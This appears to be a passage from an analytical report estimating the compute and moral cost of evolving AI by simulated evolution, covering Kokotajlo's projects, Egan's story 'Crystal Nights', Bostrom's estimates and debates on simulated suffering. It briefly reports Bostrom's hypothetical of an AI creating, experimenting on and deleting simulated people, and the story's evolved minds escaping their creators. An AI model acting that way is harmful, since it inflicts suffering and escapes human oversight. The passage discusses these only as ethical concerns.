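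Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that at least one of his five projects, or something similar, would lead to transformative AI. The main way he could imagine them all failing was that they needed a mental structure so rare that even the Crystal Nights search could not find it. He did not try to estimate how likely that was. The bias from observing only successful histories is one reason to take this possibility seriously.

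Another of his projects, Neuromorph, resembles the abstract search. Programmers would scan a person's brain, simulate it, filling gaps in the scan with random but plausible details, and run the simulation for a simulated year to see if it learned anything. They would then adjust the design and repeat the process for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each. That makes 10^10 one-year lives, or 200 million times fewer candidates than the abstract search in the table of four reruns (own calculation). Neuromorph can use so few because it starts with the wiring of a human brain and improves the design by gradient descent instead of natural selection.

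### The story behind the name

Kokotajlo took the name from Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008). Its main character, Daniel Cliff, is a rich businessman who owns a processor made from a single crystal, far faster than any other computer. He wants to use it to evolve conscious AI before a rival builds one. Julie Dehghani, the researcher he most wants to hire, walks out. She asks him whether he has any idea how many sentient creatures lived and died on the way to *Homo sapiens*, and how much they suffered.

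Cliff goes ahead with Lucien Crace, who has a doctorate in genetic programming. Their world, Sapphire, contains crab-like creatures called Phites, built from simple beads with no biochemistry. The Phites can rearrange their beads, and they copy useful organs by dissecting their rivals. When one population looks promising, Crace instantly erases ten million others, which Cliff considers the most painless extinctions in history.

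When Cliff wants the creatures to develop language, he and Crace make selection crueller by creating famines that only cleverer creatures can survive. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers making their deaths quicker, but Crace objects that a shorter period of hunger would motivate them less. Then the Phites begin to talk, and Cliff finds the word "grief" in a list of their topics. He abolishes death, and also birth, to keep the population within the computer's capacity. The Phites discover what their world is and study the physics of ours. They escape into a new universe that they create, taking the crystals with them, and Cliff is badly burned. At the end he dreams of a universe of his own, with workers in it.

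The story is fiction and does not estimate the lives or computation required, but it describes a trade-off that a real project would face. Cliff can select painlessly as long as he only has to recognise what he wants. When he no longer knows how to get it, he turns to famine and has to rely on large numbers of deaths.

### A rerun of human history

The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. The ape rerun would contain about ten times as many lives. Crystal Nights would contain slightly fewer if every creature had a human-sized brain and lived for 32 years.

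In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. Those numbers give 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about ten times his estimate. An average life of 30 years is used here instead, because so many people died in childhood. With 117 billion people and 10^15 FLOP/s for each brain, the total is 10^35 FLOP, within his range. Cotra's evolution anchor is about a million times that total (own calculations).

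Bostrom used the figure in an argument about whether we live in a simulation. If advanced civilisations ran many such "ancestor simulations", most people with experiences like ours would be simulated. He argued that these civilisations would have enough computing power to do so. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate the full history of human minds in less than a millionth of a second. The same machine would perform Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in a tenth of a second (own calculation).

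He added almost no computation for the world around the simulated people, because the program only has to keep them from noticing anything odd. It can leave the inside of the Earth blank and fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope. A rerun of evolution has less freedom to take such shortcuts. A nematode wouldn't notice them, but its survival depends on its surroundings, so careless shortcuts would change what evolves. An ancestor simulation can also start with a finished human brain, which is what a rerun is supposed to find.

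Human history contains about 4 × 10^12 life-years and 10^31 neuron-seconds. The abstract search with one-minute tests has nearly the same totals, but spreads them over 17 million times as many lives (own calculations).

### Which of these lives could suffer

If a rerun kept evolution's cruelty, nearly all the lives in it would be short and end badly, and most of them would be lived by nematodes. The next table shows how many lives would matter, depending on where the capacity to suffer begins. Each group includes those in the rows below it. The figures are this report's own calculations from the historical totals, rounded.

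| Which animals can suffer | Lives | Neuron-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All animals with neurons | 3 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^39 |
| Arthropods and vertebrates | 5 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^39 |
| Vertebrates | 5 × 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Land vertebrates | 4 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^37 |
| Hominins | 3 × 10^11 | 10^31 |

From top to bottom, the number of lives falls by 19 orders of magnitude and neuron activity by about nine. Both drops are far larger than any uncertainty about populations or lifespans.

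Bostrom raised an objection similar to Dehghani's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI might do to conscious minds inside its own computations. For example, a very capable AI that wanted to understand human psychology might create a vast number of simulated people, experiment on them and then delete them. He thought mind crime would be especially hard to avoid if people tried to produce human-like intelligence through a process resembling real evolution. He wrote that no ethics board would approve evolution's methods for use in an experiment.

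Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, count simulations of this kind among the ways a superintelligent AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. They add that parts of an AI system might suffer even if nobody intended to simulate a creature. They also think such an AI could prevent suffering. They are concerned with risks of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. A single faithful rerun would not meet that standard, since it would only repeat the Earth's history. A run made 100 times longer to correct for luck, or a civilisation that ran thousands of histories, would exceed it (own inference).

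Tomasik's worry about simulated evolution starts from the painful deaths of wild animals, and he thinks small animals deserve attention because there are so many. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that the number of individual animals matters more than the number of species to anyone who cares about sentient beings. He adds that someone who believes most wild lives contain more bad than good may prefer fewer of them. He even shakes out his bed sheet every day in case his weight crushes dust mites. He calculates that a mite's brain has a volume of about 2 × 10^-8 cubic centimetres. Some 90 billion such brains would fill the space of one human brain (own calculation). He suspects, though, that mites have smaller neurons and get far more out of each one.

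Nobody knows how many neurons an experience needs, but many people doubt that nematodes feel anything. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and it could pull away from harmful heat and chemicals by simple reflex, without any experience. Someone who gave only a one-in-a-million chance that nematodes can suffer, and counted every life equally, would still expect six times as many suffering nematodes as there are vertebrates in the whole rerun. If the same person weighted each animal by its number of neurons, the nematodes would matter less than a 30,000th as much as the vertebrates (own calculations). Some philosophers also object to the first calculation in principle, because it lets a tiny probability outweigh everything else if it is multiplied by a large enough number.

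A more sweeping objection is that nothing in a simulation suffers. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a mind is no more a mind than a simulated rainstorm is wet. If he was right, the moral total is zero for all four reruns, however many creatures they contain. In his simulation argument, Bostrom assumes instead that a computer with the right structure would have the same experiences as a brain. He described this assumption as common but not universal in the philosophy of mind. People who accept it can still disagree about how much detail the structure needs. A model that represents hundreds of neurons with a single unit might reproduce a worm's movements but leave out whatever makes the worm feel pain, if it feels any.

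People who agree about which creatures can suffer may still disagree about whether a rerun would be wrong. In Egan's story, Cliff asks Dehghani whether she is grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. She answers that nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose, and that people could not have existed any other way. A programmer who could build an AI another way would have neither excuse. Someone who thinks most animal lives are worth living would object less to a rerun, and might count a large number of lives in its favour.

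The choice of unit also affects which design does less harm. The ape rerun is more than a million times better than the abstract search if every death counts equally, but the search is better if we count time spent suffering, provided that its tests are no more unpleasant than an ape's life. A candidate that solves puzzles for a minute need not suffer at all, and the program can stop it without warning.

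Programmers could also make the other reruns kinder by removing creatures by score instead of by starvation, leaving out parasites, and making death painless. Because Kokotajlo's creatures come back to life, they would also need fewer newborns, which account for most deaths in nature. But an animal that never feels hunger or injury may have less reason to learn, and nobody knows whether it could learn equally well from warning signals that don't hurt.
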